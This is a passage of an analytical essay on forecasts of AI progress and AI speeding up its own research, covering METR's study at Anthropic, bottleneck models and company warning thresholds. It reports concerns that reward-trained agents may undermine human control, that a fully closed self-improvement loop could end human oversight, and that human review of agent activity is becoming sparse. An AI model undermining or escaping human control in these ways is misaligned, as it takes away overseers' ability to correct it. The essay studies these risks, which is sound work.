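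Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that analysis in autumn 2025, made the opposite mistake. He expected AI to speed up AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He also extended METR's trend to predict a time horizon of 16 hours by the end of the year, but public models had reached 27 hours by November. Earlier in 2025, he had thought AI could fully automate AI research before 2028 only if a large breakthrough broke the trend. His main forecast is still unresolved. He gave a 6% chance to Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI", better than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by early 2027, and named July 2027 as the date by which anyone could declare Anthropic wrong.

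Cotra, who now works at METR, revised her forecast even sooner. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and probably between 15 and 40. The record was then about five hours, but in February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at around 12. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she called her software forecasts "much too conservative" and guessed that agents would pass 100 hours by December.

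METR's figure in November was 27 hours, which is closer to the forecast Cotra abandoned than to the one that replaced it. This doesn't quite vindicate the first forecast, because METR had built new and harder tasks by then, and Cotra's 100 hours referred to tasks like the old ones, which could no longer measure the best models. But it is a reason not to abandon a forecast because of one result, particularly one with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours.

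Her other predictions for the year are a better test because there were ten of them, covering different kinds of work. In each of five areas (games, logistics, video, game design and mathematics), she chose one task she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by December and one she gave 20%. If she was well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the first kind and one of the second. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her scores for mid-August. Of the easier tasks, AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that year's mathematics olympiad, and had probably made a passable choose-your-own-adventure game. It was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, and it was close to making a coherent four-minute film. Of the harder tasks, AI had managed only the one in mathematics, a paper good enough for a top journal, and she wasn't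 sure AI could have written up the result by itself.

That is close to the expected score with more than four months left, and Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of schedule, but nobody seemed to have let an AI organise a wedding from start to finish. She also noted that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

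### When everyone changes their mind together

These individual changes were part of a wider pattern. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks the dates a group of forecasters published for AGI. The dates moved earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, everyone who changed their date, except Todd, moved it later. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier again.

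A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't know in advance which way the next revision will go, since anything they expect to learn should already be in the forecast. Forecasters can still revise in the same direction at the same time, because they all read the same news, but the news has to justify the size of the revision. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast about such questions, points out that Epoch's capabilities index had been rising at its new, faster rate since September 2024, including the months when people were losing confidence. GPT-5 was exactly on trend in August 2025, but the public saw it as a flop. Wiblin had just finished a video on why forecast dates were moving later when opinion turned, and he called it possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever published.

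So some of the swing probably came from impressions rather than measurements. That can be reasonable, because impressions can reflect things that benchmarks miss, and the coding agents of late 2025 were more useful. But it suggests giving less weight to any single round of revisions, including the one in November 2026.

Christiano's change of view is harder to dismiss, because he had argued for years that AI would develop gradually. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) described him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off relatively gradually and be made safe. In September 2026, when he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit, he said he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

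Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, gave two reasons for concern. First, AI might fully automate AI research within several months to several years, and the resulting feedback loop could produce more progress in methods within six months than the past decade did. Second, companies train agents to get as much reward as they can, and recent incidents suggested to him that this can lead agents to undermine human control. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Those numbers imply an average risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years, so he expects the risk to rise but doesn't claim to know when it will be highest.

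A forecasting tournament couldn't usefully score this forecast. If nothing terrible happens by September 2027, Christiano's 4% gets a Brier score of 0.0016 and a sceptic's 0.1% gets 0.000001. Both scores are excellent, and an uneventful year would provide almost no evidence about which of them was right. Christiano said his numbers are subjective beliefs and don't come from a model. They are useful because he knows the technical arguments well and used to find the gradual picture more convincing. But his new position on OpenAI's board might give him reasons to soften what he writes.

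Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, thinks records like these should make everyone less confident. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), he wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if language models could do most economically useful mental work better than experts within three to five years, or if they had improved only in ordinary ways in five years. As evidence, he cited his own view from about 2018 to 2021, when he considered language models toys, even after GPT-3 came out.

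He bases his case for a plateau on the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget grew tenfold in its first three years and fourfold in the next four, and it put people on the Moon within eleven years of its creation. Anyone extending that trend would have expected a base on Mars. Then its share fell by half, and more than fifty years later nobody had returned to the Moon's surface. AI's progress has also come partly from spending much more each year.

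On the other side, Carlini could find no law that would limit language models the way physics stops a hot-air balloon from reaching the Moon. Models had repeatedly done things that people said they never would. He invited sceptics to write down a limit in advance and to change their minds if AI crossed it. The last barrier he could think of was producing new knowledge. By August 2026, according to Planned Obsolescence, AI agents had found machine-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, so anyone who had chosen that limit should have changed their mind.

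Carlini wrote in March 2025, and most of the evidence since then points to fast progress. A plateau should have started to show by now, and it hasn't. The range of reasonable forecasts is still wide, but more of it lies on the fast side than when he wrote. That uncertainty doesn't justify waiting, because the range starts as early as next year and runs to 2040.

### Good at benchmarks, good at turning points?

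Most forecasts that are scored for accuracy are about benchmarks, because benchmarks give clear results. If the view of AI as a power tool turns out to be wrong, it will be because what people are needed for has changed. People who forecast benchmarks well may not be able to forecast that change.

The tournament provides a little discouraging evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than the least accurate. But few of the 38 questions were about AI, and they all concerned the next three years, so the comparison could easily have missed a weak connection.

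Forecasts of benchmark scores and of human-level AI are related to some extent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025. Epoch points out that this link isn't obvious, because someone could expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is far away. Narayanan, for example, could predict every score correctly and still disagree completely with Amodei.

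*AI 2027* provides the most direct comparison, because the same people forecast both benchmarks and the speed-up of AI research at the same time. Their benchmark forecasts were fairly close. Their estimate of the speed-up was far too high in the original scenario, then far too low in the August forecast, which used a model they had spent months improving. Watching benchmarks carefully did not prevent either error.

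In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026) gives at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved. He cites many benchmark results. The best score on the programming problems in SWE-bench rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. When AI agents fine-tuned small language models to do better on set tests, they achieved about half the improvement that human experts did.

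But Clark's 60% doesn't follow directly from any score. It rests on his argument that AI research is mostly hard, unglamorous engineering, in which people enlarge a system, see what breaks and fix it. He doesn't think AI can yet have radical new ideas, but suspects it may not need them. Someone could accept every number in his essay, reject that argument and arrive at 10%. Cotra gave 10%, though for a much earlier date, the end of 2026. She thought AI still lacked research judgement and creativity, but she could no longer see "any solid trend" that ruled it out.

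Forecasters can at least ask about the turning point itself, for example whether a company would rather lose its researchers or its AI. That question is about what people still contribute, and it has an answer, even if only insiders know it. One of the 2022 tournament's questions for 2030 was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI exists, but his saying so would not show whether anyone at an AI company still had work to do. The superforecasters gave it a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%, though there were only five domain experts.

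## AI that speeds up AI research

Machinists use lathes to make parts for better lathes, but a person designs each new lathe. A language model could contribute a great deal to the design of a better model. Making one is mostly computer work, such as writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, and models have become good at much of it.

If AI did all of this work, the fifth condition of the power-tool view would fail by definition. Other conditions would probably fail too, because people who no longer did the research would find it harder to check the results or to notice a system working against them. Cars and electricity never came close to taking over the research that improved them, so AI research is the most likely place for AI to stop being a power tool.

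Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark co-wrote, defines the full loop, recursive self-improvement, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and acknowledges that Anthropic has not achieved this yet. In May 2026 Clark thought someone could demonstrate it within a year or two, at least with a model well behind the best ones. A weaker loop is already running, in which people use AI to build a better model, which helps them build the next one.

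### Whether the loop speeds up or fades

Help from AI doesn't guarantee an explosion, because later improvements may be harder to find than earlier ones. Suppose AI does all the research on algorithms and training methods while the number of chips stays the same. Let K be the total research effort so far, and let A be the quality of the software, measured by how much useful work the same chips can do with it. A simple model is

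A = K^r

so each doubling of total effort produces r doublings of software quality. Once the software is twice as good, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers, and effort builds up twice as fast. Each doubling of quality therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for five doublings, if the first takes six months |
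|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Takes twice as long | 15.5 years |
| 1 | Takes the same time | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | Takes 11% less time | 2 years |
| 2 | Takes 29% less time | 17 months |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. If r stayed above 1, software would become infinitely good by a definite date, which is impossible, so r would eventually have to fall. But five doublings make software 32 times better, and a fall in r after that would come too late for anyone who needed time to prepare.

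Past progress is a poor guide to r, because developers were hiring people and buying chips while they improved their methods. Software could have improved quickly because r was high or because effort was growing very fast.

The model also covers only software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, an economics paper, adds two more kinds of feedback. Research in one field can make research in another more productive (better chips, for example, help people develop better algorithms), and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. So growth could be explosive even if r is below 1 for software alone, although feedback that depends on chip factories should take longer than feedback that depends only on code.

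### People and chips as bottlenecks

AI does not yet do all the research. If it does a share a of the work and does that share s times faster than people would, the whole process goes faster by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

This is Amdahl's law again, with 1 − a as the part that people still do at the old speed:

| Share of the work automated (a) | AI ten times faster | AI a hundred times faster |
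|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

Most of the speedup from automating research comes when the last few parts are automated. Automating the final 5% could matter more than automating everything before it. A company could hand half its research to AI without quite doubling its speed, and an outsider might wrongly conclude that automation doesn't matter much.

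In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio (another pioneer of neural networks) and 20 co-authors published a paper that raised the prospect of a year's progress in about five weeks, a speed-up of about 10.4 times (52/5). By the formula, an AI that works ten times faster than people would fall just short of that even if it did all the work. One that works a hundred times faster would need to do at least 91% of it. These conditions are demanding even before accounting for any shortage of chips.

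The automated share also changes, because companies work on whatever is holding them up. When Claude began producing more code than Anthropic's engineers could review, Anthropic added an automated reviewer that now reads every proposed change. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website for Claude. People still have to find many of the bugs, but the reviewer reduces 1 − a, the share of work left to them.

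Computing power is harder to get around. AI can propose a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but every one of them needs chips. The question is how far extra thought can make up for fewer experiments. Economists often describe substitution of this kind with a formula such as

R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where R is the rate of progress, L is research labour (human or AI), C is computing power, and ρ measures how well one can replace the other. The equal weights here are only for illustration. If the supply of chips stays fixed, more labour has these effects:

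| How well thought replaces chips | Ten times the labour | A hundred times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (ρ very negative) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poorly (ρ = −1) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Fairly well (ρ close to 0) | 3.2 | 10 | Almost none |

The middle row is the bottleneck formula with half the work automated. If the top row is right, we should expect no software explosion, however good AI researchers become. The bottom row would make one a serious possibility.

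There is little evidence about which row is right, and it points both ways. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic expects computing power alone to determine the pace if AI systems start building their successors, and it lists chip manufacturing and electricity grids among the things that could stall progress before then.

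The cost of AI labour may also be a limit. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) read from an OpenAI graph that the company's researchers who used AI most were each spending about $7,500 a day on it by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. dprkay thinks only a few more doublings are affordable, even if the real cost is a tenth of that. More efficient models would postpone the limit, but dprkay thinks perhaps only by a few months.

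### Anthropic's figures on its own work

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines regardless of quality. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that the coding agents must still have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. But this assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

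Asking researchers how much AI speeds up their work is easier, but they may not know. In March 2026, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams estimated how much more they produced with AI, and their median answer was four times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that if this were true, Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all its AI in exchange for its technical staff doing four hours of work in every hour, including their thinking and meetings. Redwood Research considers this very unlikely, and Anthropic expects the real figure to be somewhat lower than four.

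There are good reasons for doubt. A METR trial in early 2025 found that experienced programmers working on open-source software took about 20% longer with AI tools. Those tools are long out of date, and in August 2025 METR began repeating the trial with newer ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the new results were unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial probably missed those who gained most.

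In a later survey, METR (2026) asked people separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimates of the increase in the work's value were only 1.4 to 2 times. Some of the extra speed evidently goes into less valuable work.

Tests of particular research skills avoid this problem. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that these numbers depend on how slow the original code was, but the comparisons between models and with people still hold.

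Claude has also run a whole research project. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

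Choosing what to do next is a harder test of whether people are still needed. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a person had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude what it would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. It judged the best model of November 2025 better than the person's choice in 51% of the moments, and the best model of April 2026 better in 64%. Each figure has a margin of error of about eight points.

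Any sensible adviser should do well against choices already known to be bad. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the person had chosen well, models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If good and bad choices were equally common, a model that scored 64% on the bad choices and 20% on the good ones would beat the researcher about 42% of the time. Anthropic's researchers presumably choose well more than half the time, so their lead in April 2026 was probably larger. But 42% isn't very far from half, and the models have improved since.

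In September 2026 Anthropic proposed a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from work done without AI (level 0) to work done with no human involvement (level 5). At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, grouped them into categories, and had copies of Claude judge how far AI had automated each one.

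Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, but none was fully autonomous.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's projection that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automate it by the end of that year. The projection depends on the shape of the curve drawn through the rise from 1% to 26%. A straight line through the two figures reaches half the work in February 2027, while a typical S-curve reaches it in October 2026. Both extrapolations cover only level 4, where a person still supervises. There is no trend yet for level 5, because every measurement so far is zero.

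### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

All of those figures came from Anthropic, and Claude did much of the judging. METR's study is the closest to an outside check. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

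The main result concerns well-specified tasks, where someone can say clearly what counts as success. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on these tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The judgement rested partly on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capabilities index:

| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| The team's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
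| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models together | 1.4 times |

An increase of 1.9 times means that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. The confidence interval makes this look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. The third row comes from changing assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, and at the bottom of that range, progress hardly accelerated.

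The lower figure for all developers could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) lists two other reasons METR gave why the true figure might be lower: Anthropic's models might have become too closely fitted to the tests, and the company's progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow.

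METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The index figure is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would be speeding up progress about 1.7 times. That matches the figure in the AI Futures Project's November forecast. At the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, the same calculation gives 1.24 and 2.6. If AI does its part ten times faster than people, the bottleneck formula implies that it has taken over between about a fifth and two thirds of the work. Anthropic's figure of 26% lies in that range, but the range is so wide that this is a weak test.

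Employees thought AI was helping far more. In informal polls on the company's chat system in October, they estimated that the best internal model sped up their own work by a factor of about 12 on average. METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered quickly. But the estimates of 12 and 1.7 could both be right. If employees' own work takes up a little under half the time needed for progress, doing that work 12 times faster speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. The rest of the time might go to training runs that take as long as before. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried many more ideas, but that doesn't shorten the training runs.

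METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though staff reported "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon. So in October the gains came mainly from AI helping people, and Anthropic was still using it as something close to a remarkably strong power tool.

Readers can't check most of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that the team found most informative. This included estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models, which are among the things most needed to choose values for r and ρ. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster, which may well be true. But Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that Anthropic was preparing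 for its stock market debut when the study came out, and a company about to sell shares to the public would also prefer to withhold this information.

The August figures show why outside access matters. Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below two, and it wrote that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was technically accurate, but a reader would not have guessed how close the number was to two. This mattered because Anthropic had tied an early warning threshold to a twofold speedup, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed that threshold.

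### Did AI cause the acceleration?

Even if Anthropic's progress doubled, AI may not be the reason. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain the change, but it thought that other causes besides AI had played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, proposes one such cause. When reasoning models roughly doubled the pace of progress on Epoch's index in 2024, the change came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed no sign of it. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because they weren't good enough in 2024. So perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. Nostalgebraist also points out that the pace of progress among the best models overall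 did not double twice.

This is a serious objection, and it would also explain why the figure for all developers is lower. But others can test it. If Anthropic was catching up, its progress should now continue at the new rate. If AI is driving the acceleration, progress should keep speeding up as models improve, and other companies with good coding agents should speed up as well.

The data can't distinguish between these explanations, because the size of the estimated speedup depends heavily on when one assumes the trend changed. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives Anthropic's figures from the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, progress went from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times as fast. If it changed one model later, progress became 4.28 times as fast. A single unusually good model at the end of a short series can change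 the estimate that much. The unreleased models that METR included have since made a lasting change more plausible than a one-off jump.

METR's scores could reflect both a jump and faster progress. dprkay redrew METR's graph with Claude's help and found that a large jump at Mythos, followed by progress about 1.6 or 1.7 times as fast as before, matched the scores quite well. On this view, progress was probably about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old rate. That would be consistent with AI driving the change, but dprkay admits that the margins of error are large enough that the pattern could be noise.

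Anthropic was also hiring. Two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned this, and one of them thought it was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Another researcher favoured an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted. METR's 80% is therefore best treated as the opinion of careful people who saw more than anyone else outside the company. AI had probably become a substantial cause by October, but any estimate of its exact share is close to a guess.

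### From faster research to an explosion

Mowshowitz read METR's study as evidence that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away if current trends continue. Two months earlier, in a note about Anthropic's automation figures, Narayanan had argued against this kind of inference. He wrote that people were conflating delegating a task, automating it, automating the whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion, each of which could happen without the next.

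| Step | Where it stood in late 2026 | Why the next step might not follow |
|---|---|---|
| People delegate tasks | Routine at Anthropic | A person may still have to supervise each task |
| AI automates tasks | Claude led 26% of the work, none of it fully alone | Someone still has to connect the tasks and decide which are worth doing |
| AI automates the whole research process | Not achieved | More research output may not mean better ideas |
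| Progress gets faster | About twice as fast at Anthropic, on well-specified tasks | People may still be doing an essential part |
| AI builds its own successors | Not achieved | Diminishing returns, or limits outside the software |

The order of this chain is slightly misleading, because Anthropic seems to have made faster progress without automating the whole process. A company can skip a step, so someone watching for the steps in order could miss something. The distinctions between the steps still help identify what each critic disputes.

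Narayanan mainly disputes the idea that automating the tasks in a process automates the process itself. He expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would then do the work between the tasks, which is hard to define but essential. He cites programming as a precedent, where many teams now let AI write nearly all their code, yet still need engineers and deliver software only moderately faster. He predicts that even fully automating the tasks in most office jobs won't cause an abrupt change.

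Narayanan may be right about the work in between, but how much of it there is matters more than whether it exists. If people still do 10% of the research, AI could make the whole process up to ten times faster, and if they do half, at most twice as fast. People are a bottleneck in both cases, but only the twofold speedup would feel normal to anyone outside the company. Narayanan's note gives no estimate of the share people would still do.

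He also disputes that more research leads to faster progress. He writes that, by most measures, individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed down. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas. Scientists often recognise real progress only years later, whereas AI developers can quickly test whether a new model does better. METR's study is therefore evidence against this part of his case as far as benchmark scores go, but it is little evidence of whether AI research is still producing the kind of idea that takes years to pay off.

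Narayanan's own group found direct evidence that agents are still weak at the work between tasks. It tested them on open-ended research and found limits in their creativity and judgement. Narayanan gives this result little weight because he thinks developers might overcome those limits soon. His case therefore depends mostly on the claim that organisations will always need people to connect the tasks.

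Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives more weight to such failures. In a test from the summer of 2026, researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design the experiments, run them and evaluate the results, and human researchers graded the work. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they used feedback poorly and kept going when an approach had obviously failed. This agrees with METR's finding that models were weak at designing evaluations.

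Salvaggio questions a later step, from faster progress to self-improvement. Reinforcement learning has made models much better at tasks that a program can check, and METR measured progress on such tasks. An AI that improves itself would also need to decide which problems are worth solving, and better scores on checkable tasks don't prove that it can. Salvaggio also expects self-improvement to gradually stop without new information from outside, because copies of one model share the same training and converge on the same ideas.

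The point about checkable tasks is strong. The point about feedback is weaker, because AI research does get information from outside the model. When Claude changed the training code and timed it, the result didn't depend on what Claude expected. An experiment can produce a result that no copy of a model expected. But somebody has to notice that the result matters and change direction, and the NeurIPS agents did this badly. A research loop with good experiments and poor judgement would probably improve whatever it could measure and then stall.

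In *When AI builds itself*, Clark and Marina Favaro argue that poor judgement might not hold the loop back for long. They rely on Clark's view that AI research is mostly engineering, which Claude already does well. Even if Claude never learned to choose research directions well, they think each person could direct far more work than before, so the people setting directions would be only a small bottleneck.

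This disagreement is about a, the share of the work that AI can take over, which nobody has measured for research directions. Anthropic's tests suggest that models are getting better at choosing the next step in an experiment, while the NeurIPS test suggests that models were still poor at running a whole investigation. Both can be true, because a project consists of many choices and one persistent mistake can waste the rest of the work.

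The feedback model describes the final step, and Narayanan expects limits outside the software to prevent an explosion even if AI does build its own successors. But he doesn't claim in his note that such a loop would be safe. He thinks the human bottleneck is good because people stay in control as long as they have enough points at which to intervene. A fully closed loop could end that control, and he thinks regulating such loops would be better than limiting computing power. He was glad that OpenAI at least partly agreed. The company had written that fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening and that developers "should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely".

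Chances for people to intervene are already becoming rare relative to the amount of work AI agents do. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of its agents' work each week for further checks, and about 50 of them reach a person. Narayanan sees a human reviewer who slows research down as a safeguard, but a company trying to stay ahead of its rivals has a reason to treat that reviewer as a bottleneck and automate the job.

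## Warning signs fixed in advance

A company can always give a sensible reason for automating one more reviewer's job, such as that the last step did no harm or that a rival may already be taking the next one. To avoid deciding under pressure, it can choose its stopping point by setting a warning threshold. This is a measurable level, fixed in advance, at which a developer or government has said it will act.

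Thresholds let people prepare without agreeing on a forecast. Someone who finds Clark's forecast of AI building its own successor by the end of 2028 far too confident could still agree with him about what a company should do if AI doubled the pace of its research. Setting a threshold in advance also makes it harder to change later. Narayanan's test of a good enough personal assistant had no scoring rule, so nobody could say for certain whether coding agents had passed it.

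### What makes a sign useful

A useful warning sign should be measurable, appear early enough for people to react, be hard for the developer to influence, and lead to a specific action. These requirements are hard to meet together. A benchmark score is easy to measure and usually rises early, but developers can train for it. A real increase in the pace of progress is harder to fake, but it becomes visible only after the research that caused it.

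Anthropic has faced these difficulties since September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for handling dangerous abilities. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the first year. The policy called for testing a model's autonomy with placeholder tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Staff replaced these with tests they considered better, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. They also finished one round of testing three days late, and the next version of the policy extended the interval between rounds from three months to six.

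The early policy also called for a sixfold safety margin in computing power, so that tests would give warning before a larger model became dangerous. Anthropic admitted that its methods couldn't predict such a margin with confidence and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

These lapses probably did no harm, and few companies publish a list of their own. But the lapses show how easily people can change a threshold they set themselves when they find a reason to. The old test is also out of date. Public models passed a time horizon of two hours in 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues now put the best at 27 hours. Models would have triggered a warning set at two to eight hours long ago, but the end game has not yet come. At METR's current doubling time, the horizon more than triples in the six months between rounds of tests.

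An alarm that goes off too often can still be worth having. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a discontinuity, a jump well above the earlier trend, in the next year. A certain sign appears in 80% of cases where a discontinuity follows and in 20% of cases where none does. Once the sign appears, the chance of a discontinuity is

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

In a hundred such cases, the sign would appear 26 times, and 18 of those would be false alarms. The chance of a discontinuity would therefore be about 31% if the sign appeared and about 3% if it didn't. The sign is very informative, although a discontinuity remains unlikely either way.

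A 31% chance justifies any precaution that costs less than 31% of the loss it would prevent. More monitoring would easily qualify, but shutting down a research programme might not. This is a reason to set several thresholds, with cheap actions at the first and expensive ones later. A second sign that was equally reliable and independent of the first would raise the chance from 31% to 64%. But most of the signs available today come from the same few models and companies, so a second sign usually raises the chance by much less.

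The 80% and 20% figures are the weak point in this calculation. Howe could count false alarms by training small models that were unable to learn the skill. But nobody has a collection of AI companies, some that went through an end game and some that didn't, so the reliability of any real threshold is a matter of judgement.

### The thresholds at three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published thresholds for AI's ability to do AI research. The current version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic sees or expects a doubling in the pace at which its models improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two years used to.

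The doubling must also meet other criteria. Anthropic compares the pace with both what it would have expected without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without that help. Automation, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the change. Further acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model reaches "High" if its effect, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, is like giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical" means fully automated research. OpenAI would recognise it by either an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI said it would halt further development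 at this level until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

That is a much stronger commitment than extra monitoring, but the second sign of the Critical level, which OpenAI itself called a lagging indicator, would come late. Three months at five times the old pace would produce 15 months of ordinary progress before the company had to stop.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also separates automation from acceleration. A model meets the automation threshold if it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. It meets the acceleration threshold if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Google DeepMind listed both thresholds as not reached when it released Gemini 4 Argon. FutureSearch estimated about a 31% chance that Google DeepMind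 will report that a model has crossed a threshold before the end of 2027.

All three companies set their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have crossed them. The thresholds are also hard to compare. An acceleration of 2.5 times would be well past Anthropic's threshold but only half the fivefold pace in OpenAI's framework.

### Anthropic approaches its line

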